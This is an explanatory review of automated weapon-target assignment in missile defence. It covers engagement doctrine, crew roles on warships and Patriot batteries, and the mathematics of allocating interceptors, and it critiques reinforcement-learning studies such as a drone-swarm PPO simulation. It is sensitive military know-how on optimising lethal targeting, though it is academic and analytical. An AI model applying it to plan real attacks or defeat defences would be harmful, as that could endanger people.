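# Automated weapon-target assignment in missile defence and its evaluation against human experts

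## Who decides which interceptor goes to which threat

Weapon-target assignment means deciding which weapons to use against which threats, how many to use, and when. In missile defence the weapons are mostly interceptors, which are missiles or other munitions fired to destroy an incoming threat. The threats include ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, rockets, drones and aircraft. The decision is easy with one threat and a full magazine, but hard when ten missiles arrive together and the defender has twelve interceptors, some of which cannot reach some of the missiles in time.

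Trained crews now assign interceptors to threats with considerable help from computers. Researchers have written many algorithms that could take over more of this work, and most published studies test those algorithms against one another. Such tests don't show whether the algorithms decide better than trained people, which depends first on what those people do.

### An engagement from detection to assessment

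The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual *Air and Missile Defense Operations*, divides an engagement into six steps and notes that the other services use different words for similar actions. The first step is surveillance, in which sensors watch the airspace continuously. Detection follows when a sensor picks up an object of possible military interest. The crew then tracks the object by recording its successive positions, and identifies it as friendly or hostile. Identification includes classification, which establishes what sort of object it is, such as a cruise missile, and discrimination, which separates real threats from decoys.

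The fourth step is threat evaluation and weapons assignment. Threat evaluation estimates what the threat is heading for, where it will strike and when. These estimates help the crew rank the threats, but the ranking also depends on choices that commanders made before the attack. Commanders list the assets to defend, based on how critical each one is to the mission, how vulnerable it is and how likely the enemy is to attack it. The overall commander then sets a level of protection for each. For ballistic missile defence, the levels run from 0, where the commander accepts the risk and provides no active defence, to 4, which is close to leak-proof. Weapons assignment then pairs each threat with a unit, launcher or missile. Some missiles need a sensor to support them in flight, so the assignment can include a radar.

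The last two steps are to engage the threat and assess the result. How many interceptors to fire, and whether to wait for a result before firing again, depend on the probability of kill, which is the chance that one shot of a given weapon stops a given threat. If it is 70 per cent, one shot leaves a 30 per cent chance of a leaker, a threat that gets past the defence. Two shots leave a 9 per cent chance if they succeed or fail independently. That would just meet the U.S. Army's example design goal of less than 10 per cent leakage.

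A firing doctrine is a fixed rule for engagements, such as firing two interceptors at each threat. The two can launch close together (a salvo) or at set intervals (a ripple). A ripple suits a ballistic missile that may manoeuvre on the way down, because the crew can time one shot before the manoeuvre and the other after it. Under shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires once, checks, and fires again only if the threat has survived. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, this uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per threat instead of two, and the same 9 per cent of threats get through. However, the crew needs enough time to check and fire again. In a saturating attack they may not have it, and may have to fire once at each threat and move on without checking.

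All of this describes hard-kill, which physically destroys a threat. Soft-kill diverts it with decoys or jamming. Johnson, Green and colleagues count both as kills in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023). When a ship's crew decides how to counter a threat, it can use either or both.

### The people at the consoles

On an American warship, the tactical action officer usually decides which interceptor goes to which threat. This officer stands watch in the combat information centre, a room of radar displays and weapon consoles. *Division Officer Training*, an undated Navy training sheet, describes the officer as the captain's representative for the use of weapons and the defence of the ship. The captain appoints qualified officers in writing and usually gives them weapons release authority, the power to order fire.

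Radar and electronic warfare operators detect contacts. A tracking supervisor oversees the operators who track aircraft and missiles and the operator who enters identifications. The tactical action officer assesses the situation, and a weapons coordinator passes the engagement orders to the gun and missile teams. The captain or the tactical action officer also orders the electronic warfare team to use jamming and chaff (radar-reflecting material that confuses a missile's seeker). The same person therefore decides on both hard-kill defences (guns and missiles) and soft-kill defences (jamming and chaff).

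A Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, shows how an officer has to make decisions from partial information that arrives in stages. In its scenario, a receiver picks up a radar emission from the direction of a hostile country, and the equipment compares it with radar types in its memory. This gives the officer a bearing and a probable identity but no range. Moments later, the air search radar registers a faint return at the edge of its coverage, and the two reports together fix the contact's position.

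Ground batteries divide the work among fewer people. Patriot is the U.S. Army's mobile surface-to-air missile system for use against aircraft and missiles. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the three soldiers in its control van. The tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or warrant officer, makes most of the firing decisions. The tactical control assistant helps confirm that tracks are hostile, readies the launchers, presses the launch switch, and monitors the impacts. A communications operator handles reports and keeps the log. One level up, at the battalion, a tactical director and an assistant work at two more consoles in a coordination centre, according to the Army manual *FM 44-100-2*.

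Machines can enter this arrangement in several ways. A decision aid recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. With a human in the loop, the system can prepare an engagement, but a person must approve each one. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Graves and colleagues note that Patriot can already run various functions in this last way, with the operator stepping in only to break off an engagement.

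### Whether a track is hostile, and what to fire at it

Deciding whether a track is hostile draws on different evidence from deciding which weapon to use against it, and the two decisions go wrong in different ways. Discussions of automated missile defence often merge them.

Identification relies on evidence of who or what an object is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) lists point of origin, visual recognition, electronic identification signals and adherence to airspace rules, among other sources. Under the last of these, an aircraft that keeps to its assigned corridor counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile. Assignment depends instead on where the threats are going, which launchers can reach them, how many interceptors remain and how likely each shot is to succeed. Johnson and colleagues break the naval engagement into 28 functions,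 with "identify" seventh and "select attack option" twentieth.

American doctrine also separates the permissions. Identification authority lets a commander label a track. Commit authority lets a commander have a unit prepare to engage it, for instance by tracking it with a fire-control radar. Engagement authority lets a commander order the shot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the engagement decision remains separate even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority.

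An assignment algorithm takes a list of hostile tracks and works out what to fire at them (the next section sets out the formula), but it does not check whether the tracks are hostile. If the list includes a friendly aircraft, even a perfect algorithm will assign the best available interceptor to shoot it down. Patriot crews made 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, by the count that Graves and colleagues cite, and two of them struck friendly aircraft, an American F/A-18 and a British Tornado. Both aircraft had been mislabelled as incoming missiles, so a better choice of interceptor would not have saved their crews.

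Aegis warships and Patriot batteries also have an automatic identification function. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in a crowded sky, but it carries a risk that friendly or civilian aircraft will be fired on or enemy aircraft protected. Identification is a separate function from assignment and has its own error rate, so good results in assignment don't show how accurate automatic identification is.

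### Why armed forces want automation

The first reason is time. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three U.S. Navy officers, describe a fictional strike group that loses its satellite voice circuits just as a report of a missile launch comes in, and may have only minutes to respond. The time available depends on the threat's speed and the range at which sensors first detect it. The crew must complete every step from tracking the threat to launching an interceptor in that time, so late detection or slow identification leaves less time to assign interceptors.

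Assignment is harder when several threats arrive at once, because they divide the crew's attention and multiply the possible plans. With eight interceptors that can each go to any of five threats, there are 5 to the power of 8, or 390,625, ways to fire them all, before considering timing or decoys. Many of these plans are equivalent or plainly bad. Experienced officers narrow the options by rule and habit instead of searching through them all. This is fast but may miss a better combination.

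The better combination matters because interceptors are limited. A crew with an unlimited supply could fire three at every threat, but when the magazine is fixed, each extra shot at one missile leaves one fewer interceptor for the others, including missiles that have not yet appeared. A doctrine of firing two per threat empties a magazine of 24 after 12 threats, even if the first shot at each one succeeds.

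In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, naval researchers Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021) add fatigue, stress and limited training to the reasons for automating, and open with four accidents as illustrations. The accidents give only limited support for automated assignment, because none involved choosing the wrong weapon for a real threat. Two were collisions between ships, one was a grounding, and in the fourth the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a military aircraft. The team's main product is a table that matches AI methods to steps in the engagement. It is based on the researchers' own scoring, not on trials, so it is a reasonable guide to where automation might help but does not measure whether it does.

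### Four meanings of "as good as an expert"

A study that claims a machine matches experts needs an expert baseline, which is the measured performance of trained people on the same task. The choice of people matters because a machine could outperform a typical crew but not experienced specialists. When Graves and colleagues visited Patriot units, they saw only lieutenants in the control officer's seat, and in one case a private, nearly the lowest rank in the Army, routinely worked the assistant's console. The specialists they consulted as experts had often spent many years on the system.

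It matters just as much what the study measures, and there are at least four candidates:

- the outcome of the engagement, such as leakers or damage;
- agreement with the choices that experts make;
- speed;
- the number of valid options that the machine or person produces.

An invented example shows how an officer and a computer can assign the same weapons differently. Three missiles, A, B and C, are approaching a convoy, each aimed at a different ship. The escort has four interceptors, each with a 70 per cent probability of killing any missile it is fired at. It also has one decoy, which has an even chance of diverting C and no effect on A or B. There is time for only one round of firing. An experienced officer takes 20 seconds and follows the two-per-threat doctrine, assigning two interceptors to A, two to B and the decoy to C. A computer takes one second and proposes two interceptors for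 A, one for B, and one for C along with the decoy.

If all the shots and the decoy work independently, the officer's plan lets through 0.68 missiles on average (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.50) and the computer's plan 0.54 (0.09 + 0.30 + 0.15), so the computer's plan has the better expected outcome. But if B is heading for a troopship that the commander values at five times either of the other vessels, the expected loss is 1.04 under the officer's plan and 1.74 under the computer's, so the officer's plan is better with the same shots. The computer minimised the expected number of leakers when it should have minimised the expected loss. If its designers had given it the commander's priorities, it could have found the officer's plan or a better one. A test that counted only leakers would not have exposed this fault.

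Measuring agreement with the officer gives a different result again. The computer treats only one threat out of three as the officer does, so it would score poorly in both versions of the case, including the first, where its plan is better. A machine that copied the officer perfectly would get a perfect score but could never do better than the officer. Agreement is also a sound measure only if the experts agree with each other. When Graves and colleagues tried to build a scoring scheme for trainees, they found that Patriot specialists sometimes disagreed about the correct solution and rarely agreed on every aspect of a scenario. A low score may then only mean that the machine's plan was closer to a different expert's.

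The computer's 19-second lead matters a great deal if it leaves time for shoot-look-shoot (firing, checking the result, and firing again if needed), because fewer threats then get through or fewer interceptors are used. If both plans are ready before the moment to fire, the lead makes no difference, so a study that reports only speed doesn't show whether the lead helps.

Counting the options each side produces is the measure that most favours the computer. Suppose the computer lists ten plans while the officer is still working on one, and four of the ten send an interceptor at a missile it cannot reach. The computer has still produced six valid plans to the officer's one. A planning staff with an hour to spare might welcome the choice, but the officer on watch can carry out only one plan and first has to find out which four will not work.

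## What the mathematics says about the best assignment

The computer in the convoy example went wrong because nobody had given it the commander's priorities. A mathematical statement of the problem has to include those priorities and the chance that each interceptor stops each threat, because "the best assignment" has no definite meaning without them.

### One round of firing

In the static problem, the defender fires everything at once and sees no results until the shooting is over. The defender wants to:

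minimise Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

subject to Σ_j x_ij ≤ w_i for every i, with each x_ij a whole number (zero or more).

Here j numbers the threats and i numbers the types of weapon. V_j is the value of threat j, the loss the defender suffers if it gets through. The defender has w_i weapons of type i, and each has a probability of kill p_ij against threat j. The defender controls only x_ij, the number of weapons of type i to fire at threat j.

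The chance that one shot fails is 1 − p_ij, and raising this to the power x_ij gives the chance that all the shots of that type fail. Multiplying these chances across the weapon types (Π_i) gives the chance that the threat survives every shot. The expected loss is this chance times V_j, added up over all the threats (Σ_j). Multiplying the chances of failure is correct only if the shots succeed or fail independently.

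The formulation goes back to *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), where Manne pointed out that the problem closely resembles matching staff to jobs. The main difference is that a second interceptor fired at the same missile adds less benefit than the first, so the total benefit is not proportional to the number fired. Manne showed that a linear program, which handles only proportional relations, would still usually come close to the right answer.

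Suppose that two missiles are approaching. Missile A has a value of 10 and missile B a value of 4, and the defender has three identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of killing either missile. If the defender fires nothing, the loss is 14. If the defender fires all three at once, there are four possible plans:

| Fired at A | Fired at B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
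|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.108 | 10.108 |

The best assignment is two shots at A and one at B. Firing all three at A, the more valuable missile, doubles the expected loss, because the third shot reduces the risk from A very little and no shot is fired at B.

The formula does not include the cost of the interceptors. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) uses nearly the same formulation but adds weapon cost as a second objective. The result is a list of trade-offs between expected loss and weapon cost rather than a single best plan. In the example, the lowest expected loss is 14 with no interceptors, 7 with one, 4.2 with two and 2.1 with three. The third interceptor reduces expected loss by 2.1, and a commander who expects another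 attack may prefer to keep it.

### Sending each interceptor where it helps most

With two missiles and three interceptors, anyone can check every plan by hand. For larger attacks, an obvious shortcut is to assign the interceptors one at a time, sending each to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. In the example, the first interceptor would save 7 at A (70 per cent of 10) and 2.8 at B, so it goes to A. A second one at A would save only 2.1, because A now has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, so the second interceptor goes to B. The third would save 2.1 at A or 0.84 at B, so it goes to A. This puts two interceptors on A and one on B, which is the best plan in the table.

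denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), in *On Optimum Target Assignments*, gave an algorithm for targets with known individual values. The three worked at Lockheed's missile division and took the attacker's side, where the aim is to destroy as much value as possible, but the mathematics is the same. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, credit them with the proof that the one-at-a-time rule is optimal and extend it to any problem in which each further weapon on a target adds less than the one before.

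The savings from successive shots at A are 7, 2.1 and 0.63, and at B they are 2.8, 0.84 and 0.252. The defender wants the three largest of these six numbers. The rule finds them because both lists fall steadily, so the largest saving still available is always the next one on one of the lists. The defender never has to accept a poor shot now to reach a better one later. Hosein and Athans calculate that for n threats and m interceptors the work grows in proportion to n + m log n, so a computer can run the method quickly even with hundreds of missiles.

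The proof depends on the interceptors being interchangeable, meaning that they all have the same chance of killing a given threat, though that chance can differ between threats. Suppose instead that the defender has one long-range interceptor with a 0.8 probability of killing either missile, and one short-range interceptor that has a 0.7 probability of killing A but cannot reach B. The shortcut is to fire the long-range interceptor at A first, because that gives the largest immediate saving, 8. This uses up the only weapon that could have stopped B, so the short-range interceptor must also go to A, and the expected loss is 4.6. Firing the short-range interceptor at A and the long-range one at B reduces the expected loss to 3.8.

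### How hard the general problem is

Real defences usually have several kinds of interceptor, with different ranges and different chances of destroying each threat. Lloyd and Witsenhausen (1986), in *Weapons Allocation Is NP-Complete*, proved that this general version belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method that always gives the best answer. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A fast method for any one problem in the family would provide fast methods for all the others. Mathematicians have looked for one for decades, and most believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. Hosein and Athans state this belief as a fact when they write that the computing time of any optimal algorithm will grow exponentially.

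There are 390,625 possible plans for eight interceptors and five threats, and 10²⁰ for twenty different interceptors and ten threats. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years for the larger problem. However, good algorithms discard whole groups of plans at once by showing that none of them can beat the best plan found so far.

The proof also concerns the hardest possible cases, and many practical cases are easier. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, notes that with a single type of interceptor the best assignment can be found quickly. For a fixed number of threats, *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) gives a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum in a manageable time. Exact methods have improved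 as well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, cite a 2025 paper by Bertsimas and Paskov titled *Solving large-scale weapon target assignment problems in seconds using branch-price-and-cut*.

Engineers responded to the 1986 proof by accepting good answers instead of the best ones. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile shield programme, gives NP-completeness as its reason for using heuristics, simple rules that produce an answer quickly but don't guarantee that it is the best one. Marginal-return rules like the one above are still used, and *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts them for several units that must agree on a plan while exchanging few messages.

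The time available to compute an assignment depends on the engagement. Kline counts a heuristic as "real-time" if it finishes within the time a missile takes to launch and reach its point of impact. This definition is generous, because a crew needs the answer before its last chance to launch an interceptor. It also shows that engineers can design around the limit on computing time. For a ship with a few types of weapon facing a dozen threats, the larger difficulty is often that nobody knows the right numbers to put into the formula.

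### When several missiles are heading for the same place

The static formula gives each missile a value and adds up the losses. This works if each missile threatens something different. If ten missiles are heading for one air base and any of them could destroy it, stopping nine achieves very little. Hosein and Athans therefore also study a version that assigns values to the defended assets instead. An asset survives only if every missile heading for it is intercepted or fails to destroy it.

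This can change the best plan completely. Hosein and Athans's *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* gives an example with ten equally valuable assets, ten missiles heading for each, and 200 interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of kill. A missile that gets through has a 0.8 chance of destroying its asset. Firing two interceptors at every missile, the natural doctrine, would save 4.74 assets on average. Their algorithm instead leaves three assets undefended, fires three interceptors at every missile heading for six of the others, and fires two at every missile heading for the last one. This saves 5.30 on average. They also calculate that no plan could save more than 5.36, so theirs is within about 1 per cent of the unknown optimum.

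They call this approach preferential defence. It requires the defender to know where each missile is heading. Without that information, the defender can at best assign values to the missiles themselves. A small change in the size of the attack can also change the best plan abruptly. In another of their examples, with a kill probability of 0.8 and two interceptors for every missile, the best plan against twelve missiles per asset is to defend all ten assets. Against thirteen per asset, the best plan is to abandon three. This plan saves 5.99 assets on average, while defending all ten would save 5.88. Very different plans can therefore be worth almost the same, which is another reason for caution when a study scores a machine by how often it matches an expert's choices.

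### Firing, looking and firing again

If there is time for shoot-look-shoot, the defender can do better than firing two interceptors at A and one at B. The first interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of killing A, and if it does, the second can go to B.

Suppose the defender has time for two rounds. It fires one interceptor at each missile, sees which missiles survive, and fires the third at the survivor, or at A if both survive. The first round destroys both missiles with probability 0.49, leaving no loss. Only A survives with probability 0.21, and the expected loss after the third interceptor is 3. Only B survives with probability 0.21, and the expected loss is 1.2. Both survive with probability 0.09, and firing at A leaves an expected loss of 7, with 3 from A and 4 from B. The overall expected loss is therefore 0.21 × 3 + 0.21 × 1.2 + 0.09 × 7, or 1.512. This is 28 per cent less than the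 static plan's 2.1, and no other way of dividing the three interceptors between two rounds does better.

If there is time for three rounds, the defender can fire one interceptor at a time. To find the best order, it helps to start from the end:

- With one interceptor left and both missiles alive, firing at A leaves an expected loss of 7 (3 from A and 4 from B). Firing at B leaves 11.2, so A is the better target.
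- With two left and both alive, firing at A leads to 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.94. Firing at B leads to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2. A is better again.
- With all three left, firing at A leads to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 2.94 = 1.134. Firing at B first leads to 1.512.

The best policy is to fire at A until it is destroyed, then fire any remaining interceptors at B. Its expected loss is 1.134, which is 46 per cent below the static optimum with the same three interceptors and kill probability. The whole gain comes from seeing the result of each shot before choosing the next target.

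This calculation is a small case of the dynamic problem, which mathematicians treat as a Markov decision process. The state consists of which threats are alive, how many interceptors remain and how much time is left. The defender chooses an action, chance determines which threats survive, and the defender then faces a new state. A solution is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible state. L(S, m) denotes the lowest expected loss with a set S of live threats and m interceptors left. It equals the smallest average of L(S′, m − x) over all the assignments x that the defender could make now, where S′ is the set of threats that survive the round and m − x is the number of interceptors left after it.

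Working backwards in this way always gives the best policy, but the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. Ten threats have 1,024 possible sets of survivors, and a defender with 20 identical interceptors to fire in a round can divide them among the ten threats in about ten million ways. Researchers therefore look for policies that are nearly as good but take much less computation, including ones that a program learns by trial and error in a simulator.

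In the dynamic problem, the defender must also decide how many interceptors to hold back. Hosein and Athans give an example with two assets, two missiles heading for each, eight interceptors and a kill probability of 0.8. The best plan fires four interceptors in the first round, one at each missile, and keeps four for the survivors. If every missile that gets through destroys its asset, the expected loss is 0.024 assets, compared with 0.157 if all eight are fired at once, two at each missile. They find that adding one more interceptor to the first round can make the result worse while adding several makes it better, so a planner has to try every possible split. Kline distinguishes this problem from one in which the defender keeps interceptors for a second wave of unknown size, and so has to estimate the enemy's intentions as well as count survivors.

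### How far simple rules go

A doctrine of two interceptors per threat spreads the fire evenly without any calculation. Two papers from 2026 examine how much this costs.

Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that for identical interceptors, identical threats and a single salvo, spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible minimises the average number of threats that get through. His proof shows that if one threat has at least two more interceptors than another, moving one interceptor from the first to the second always lowers that average. With a kill probability of 0.7, for example, changing from three interceptors on one threat and one on another to two on each lowers the average from 0.327 to 0.18. Repeating this until no such pair remains gives an even spread.

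This conclusion already follows from the one-at-a-time rule of 1959, because when all the threats are alike, the next interceptor always helps most against the threat with the fewest interceptors assigned to it. Hong's comparison with random assignment is more useful. With 21 interceptors, ten threats and a kill probability of 0.8, an even spread lets through 0.37 threats on average, and random assignment lets through 1.74. With 18 interceptors, 20 threats and a kill probability of 0.9, the figures are 3.8 and 8.7. Launchers that choose targets independently would do roughly as badly as random assignment, so a computer may provide much of its benefit by coordinating them, even with a very simple rule.

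Chen and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Berkeley, let the defender see which threats have survived after each round. In their model, the defender must fire the same number of interceptors in every round. The threats differ in how hard they are to kill, but all have the same value, so the example with A and B falls outside the model. They consider three aims: killing all the threats in the shortest expected time, having the best chance of killing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already dead.

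They prove that an even spread is optimal for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to kill, or if the defender fires no more than two interceptors per round. In those cases a crew following a simple drill does as well as any machine could. An optimiser can improve on the drill only when the threats differ, for example in value, difficulty, timing or which launchers can reach them.

When the threats differ, the best first move may concentrate on the hardest threat or ignore it. In one case, the defender has three interceptors in each of three rounds and faces three threats that survive a single shot with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The best opening is two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, which the defender can almost certainly kill later. In another case, the defender has three interceptors in each of two rounds and faces one threat that survives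 a shot with probability 0.8 and three that each survive with probability 0.4. The best opening is then one shot at each of the three easier threats.

Chen and colleagues also test two greedy policies, which choose the best assignment for the current round and ignore later ones. The first maximises the chance of killing every threat in this round. The second maximises the expected number of shots that are not wasted, and over any number of rounds this number is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best policy's. The first policy has no such guarantee. With a deadline of two rounds, they construct cases in which its chance of success becomes a vanishingly small fraction of the optimum. In these cases, it assigns two interceptors to each easy threat in the first round, when it should assign one and use the rest on threats that are very hard to kill.

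These are worst cases, and average results are much better. For two to seven threats over two rounds, where the team could calculate the true optimum, each greedy policy came within about 1 per cent of it on the aim it was designed for. An even spread, which needs no information about how hard each threat is to kill, came within 15 per cent on every aim. For 10 to 30 threats, the team could only compare the policies with each other, so the 1 per cent figure has not been shown to hold for large attacks. The team also proved that, if the number of interceptors per round keeps pace with the number of threats, an even spread takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer than the best policy, however large the attack. The theorem does not give that number, and the team acknowledges that even one extra round matters in an engagement.

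Here too, the best assignment depends on the objective. For example, if two threats survive a shot with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, and four interceptors are available per round, the policy that avoids waste fires three at the harder threat and one at the easier. Firing two at each kills both threats sooner on average than any other policy.

### Best only for the assumed numbers

All of these results take the values and probabilities as given. Suppose that missile A is actually a decoy that would do no damage. Firing two interceptors at A and one at B, the best plan for the numbers the defender put in, then leaves an expected loss of 1.2, all of it from B. This is about eleven times the loss of 0.108 that a better-informed defender would have expected after firing all three at B. Shoot-look-shoot does not solve the problem. If the interceptors hit the decoy as often as they would hit a real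 missile, firing at A until it is destroyed and then at B still leaves an expected loss of 0.864.

Smaller errors may not change the best plan. With a kill probability of 0.7, firing two interceptors at A and one at B remains the best static plan for any value of A between 4 and about 44, so the commander doesn't need to know that A is worth exactly 10. If the crew suspects that A is a decoy, the plan remains best until they are more than 60 per cent sure. Firing all three at B is best only if they are more than 96 per cent sure, because the loss is so large if A is real and nothing was fired at it.

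In this example, the probability of kill affects the expected loss more than the plan. Two and one is the best plan for any probability above about 0.37, but if the true figure is 0.5, the expected loss is 4.5, more than double the forecast of 2.1. In their larger example, with ten assets, 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, Hosein and Athans find that small changes in the kill probability can significantly change how many assets the defender should protect. The chance that a missile destroys what it hits has almost no effect on the plan.

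The assumption that shots fail independently is just as important. A missile might survive the first interceptor because it manoeuvres in a way that would also defeat the second. In the extreme case, where all interceptors fired at the same missile succeed or fail together, the second shot at A adds nothing. The two-and-one assignment then leaves an expected loss of 4.2, and the defender could get the same result by firing one interceptor at each missile and keeping the third.

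Researchers who test people against an algorithm often measure performance against the calculated optimum, which they usually compute from the same numbers they gave the algorithm. If an officer notices from the radar track that A is a decoy and fires all three interceptors at B, a scoring program that still gives A a value of 10 will record an expected loss of 10.108, the highest of the four possible plans, although the true figure is 0.108.

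## Simulations that compare learned policies with other algorithms and firing doctrine

When the best policy takes too long to calculate, a program can instead learn a policy by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers usually test the learned policy against another method by running both through the same simulated attacks and comparing the damage. The other method may be a simple rule, an exact algorithm or a firing doctrine, and the value of each comparison depends on how good that method is.

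*Adaptive Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense* (1975) applied artificial intelligence techniques to allocating interceptors. *Missile defense and interceptor allocation by neuro-dynamic programming* later trained neural networks on simulated data to estimate the expected future loss from each state, L(S, m) in the previous section, instead of calculating it.

### How a program learns an assignment policy

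Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, describes each step of the process and has released the code. In his simulator, 50 explosive drones fly into an area of 200 by 200 metres that contains three zones to defend, with values of 2, 5 and 10. The defender has four fixed guns, which take time to turn towards a target and half a second to recharge after firing. The guns cannot stop every drone, so the policy has to prioritise them.

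At each decision, the policy receives 266 readings, covering the position, condition and explosive power of every drone and the direction and readiness of every gun. It also receives the drones' positions from the previous few moments, which show how they are moving. Some readings are unreliable because the simulated sensors recognise a drone with a large explosive charge only 70 per cent of the time, and one with a medium charge 40 per cent of the time.

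The policy then chooses one drone for each gun. With 50 drones and four guns, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible actions.

The reward is zero until a drone hits a zone, and it is then minus the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. Explosive power is on a scale of 1 to 3, and the penalty for a hit ranges from 2 to 30. Palmas divides these penalties by the damage that would occur if every drone got through, so the total for an attack lies between −1 and 0. Later hits count slightly less, and a hit 100 decisions in the future has about 82 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

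Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Two small neural networks share most of their layers. One gives a probability for each choice of target, and the other predicts the total reward from the current situation onwards. At first the choices are nearly random. After a batch of simulated attacks, the program compares the results with the predictions. It makes the choices that led to a result more likely if the result was better than predicted, such as −0.35 against a prediction of −0.40, and less likely if it was worse.

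PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. Let r be the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability, and let A be the amount by which the result beat the prediction. The program adjusts the network to increase the average of:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here "clip" holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Palmas starts with ε at 0.15. If a choice had a probability of 0.20 and turned out well, raising it above 0.23 in that update does not increase the average that the program is maximising. This keeps a few lucky attacks from changing the policy too much. Palmas runs 32 copies of the simulator at once and collects 512 decisions from each before updating. Training takes 80 million decisions, or about 4,900 such rounds.

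Masking speeds up training by setting the probability of impossible choices to zero, here those that aim at a drone the guns have destroyed or that has crashed. Late in an attack, when only 10 of the 50 drones are still flying, four random choices would all be valid less than 0.2 per cent of the time. With the mask, training needed about a tenth as many simulated decisions to reach a good policy. However, the mask relies on the simulator to report immediately and without error which drones are dead. A real crew has to work this out from sensor data, which takes time.

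### One network for attacks of different sizes

Palmas's network has a fixed number of inputs, so it can't handle more than 50 drones. Many recent designs solve this with attention, a technique also used in large language models. The network turns each threat into a list of numbers and scores its relevance. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the lists. Three threats might have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a fourth changes the weights, but the average is still a list of the same length, so the rest of the network doesn't have to change.

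*Dynamic Resource Target Assignment Problem for Laser Systems' Defense* uses attention in this way for lasers that defend against drone swarms. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* combines attention with PPO and masking, and uses it to represent how groups of interceptors and groups of targets affect each other. In *Optimization of Multi-Platform Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train several weapon platforms together, aiming to reduce the expected threat and use few weapons. In *Artificial intelligence in combat decision making*, Woo uses a graph neural network, which treats the problem as points joined by links, partly because older methods have to start again when the problem changes size.

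A network that accepts attacks of any size may still handle some sizes badly. For example, a simple weighted average is the same for three identical missiles as for thirty, so the designer has to give the network the number of missiles in some other way. Testing is needed to show whether a policy trained on attacks of ten missiles also works against attacks of forty.

*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) introduces an attention-based model called ARFA and reports that it outperforms "selected exact and heuristic algorithms". An exact algorithm that runs to the end finds the best assignment for its inputs, so a learned model can outperform an exact algorithm only by being faster or by finding a better assignment than the algorithm has found when its time runs out. The result therefore depends on the time limit and on which exact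 algorithm the researchers selected. The 2025 method by Bertsimas and Paskov, which solves large static problems in seconds, would be much harder to beat than an older solver.

### What the 22 per cent reduction in damage shows

Palmas compared the learned policy with a hand-written rule on 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 40.70 per cent with the learned policy and 52.14 per cent with the rule, a relative reduction of about 22 per cent. With the learned policy, the guns were locked on to a target 67 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the rule, and weapon use rose from 55 to 63 per cent. The guns therefore seem to spend less time swinging from one drone to another under the learned policy.

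The rule was a weak baseline. It is meant to give priority to powerful drones near valuable zones, and it ranks drones by a score, with the lowest score first. To calculate the score, it divides the drone's distance from each zone by that zone's value times its radius, adds the three results, and divides the sum by the drone's explosive power. Value times radius is 20 for the least valuable zone and 150 and 200 for the other two, so distance from the least valuable zone has by far the largest effect on the score.

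If two drones with equal charges are about to hit the centres of the zones worth 2 and 10, the first scores 0.92 and the second 2.95. The rule gives priority to the lower score, and so to the drone that threatens the less valuable zone. Even with three times the explosive power, the second drone scores 0.98 and still comes second, although it would do 15 times the damage. If the program follows the formula as Palmas printed it, part of the 22 per cent comes from this flaw rather than from the learned policy's performance. Someone could use the released code to correct the rule and run the comparison again.

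The score is also the same for all four guns, so it doesn't reflect where each gun is pointing. A gun takes two seconds to turn halfway round, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres. A better rule would choose for each gun, from the drones it can reach in time, the one whose destruction would prevent the most damage. Palmas lists three rules as common in real systems, including one that maximises the reduction in expected loss, but tests only his own rule and random choice.

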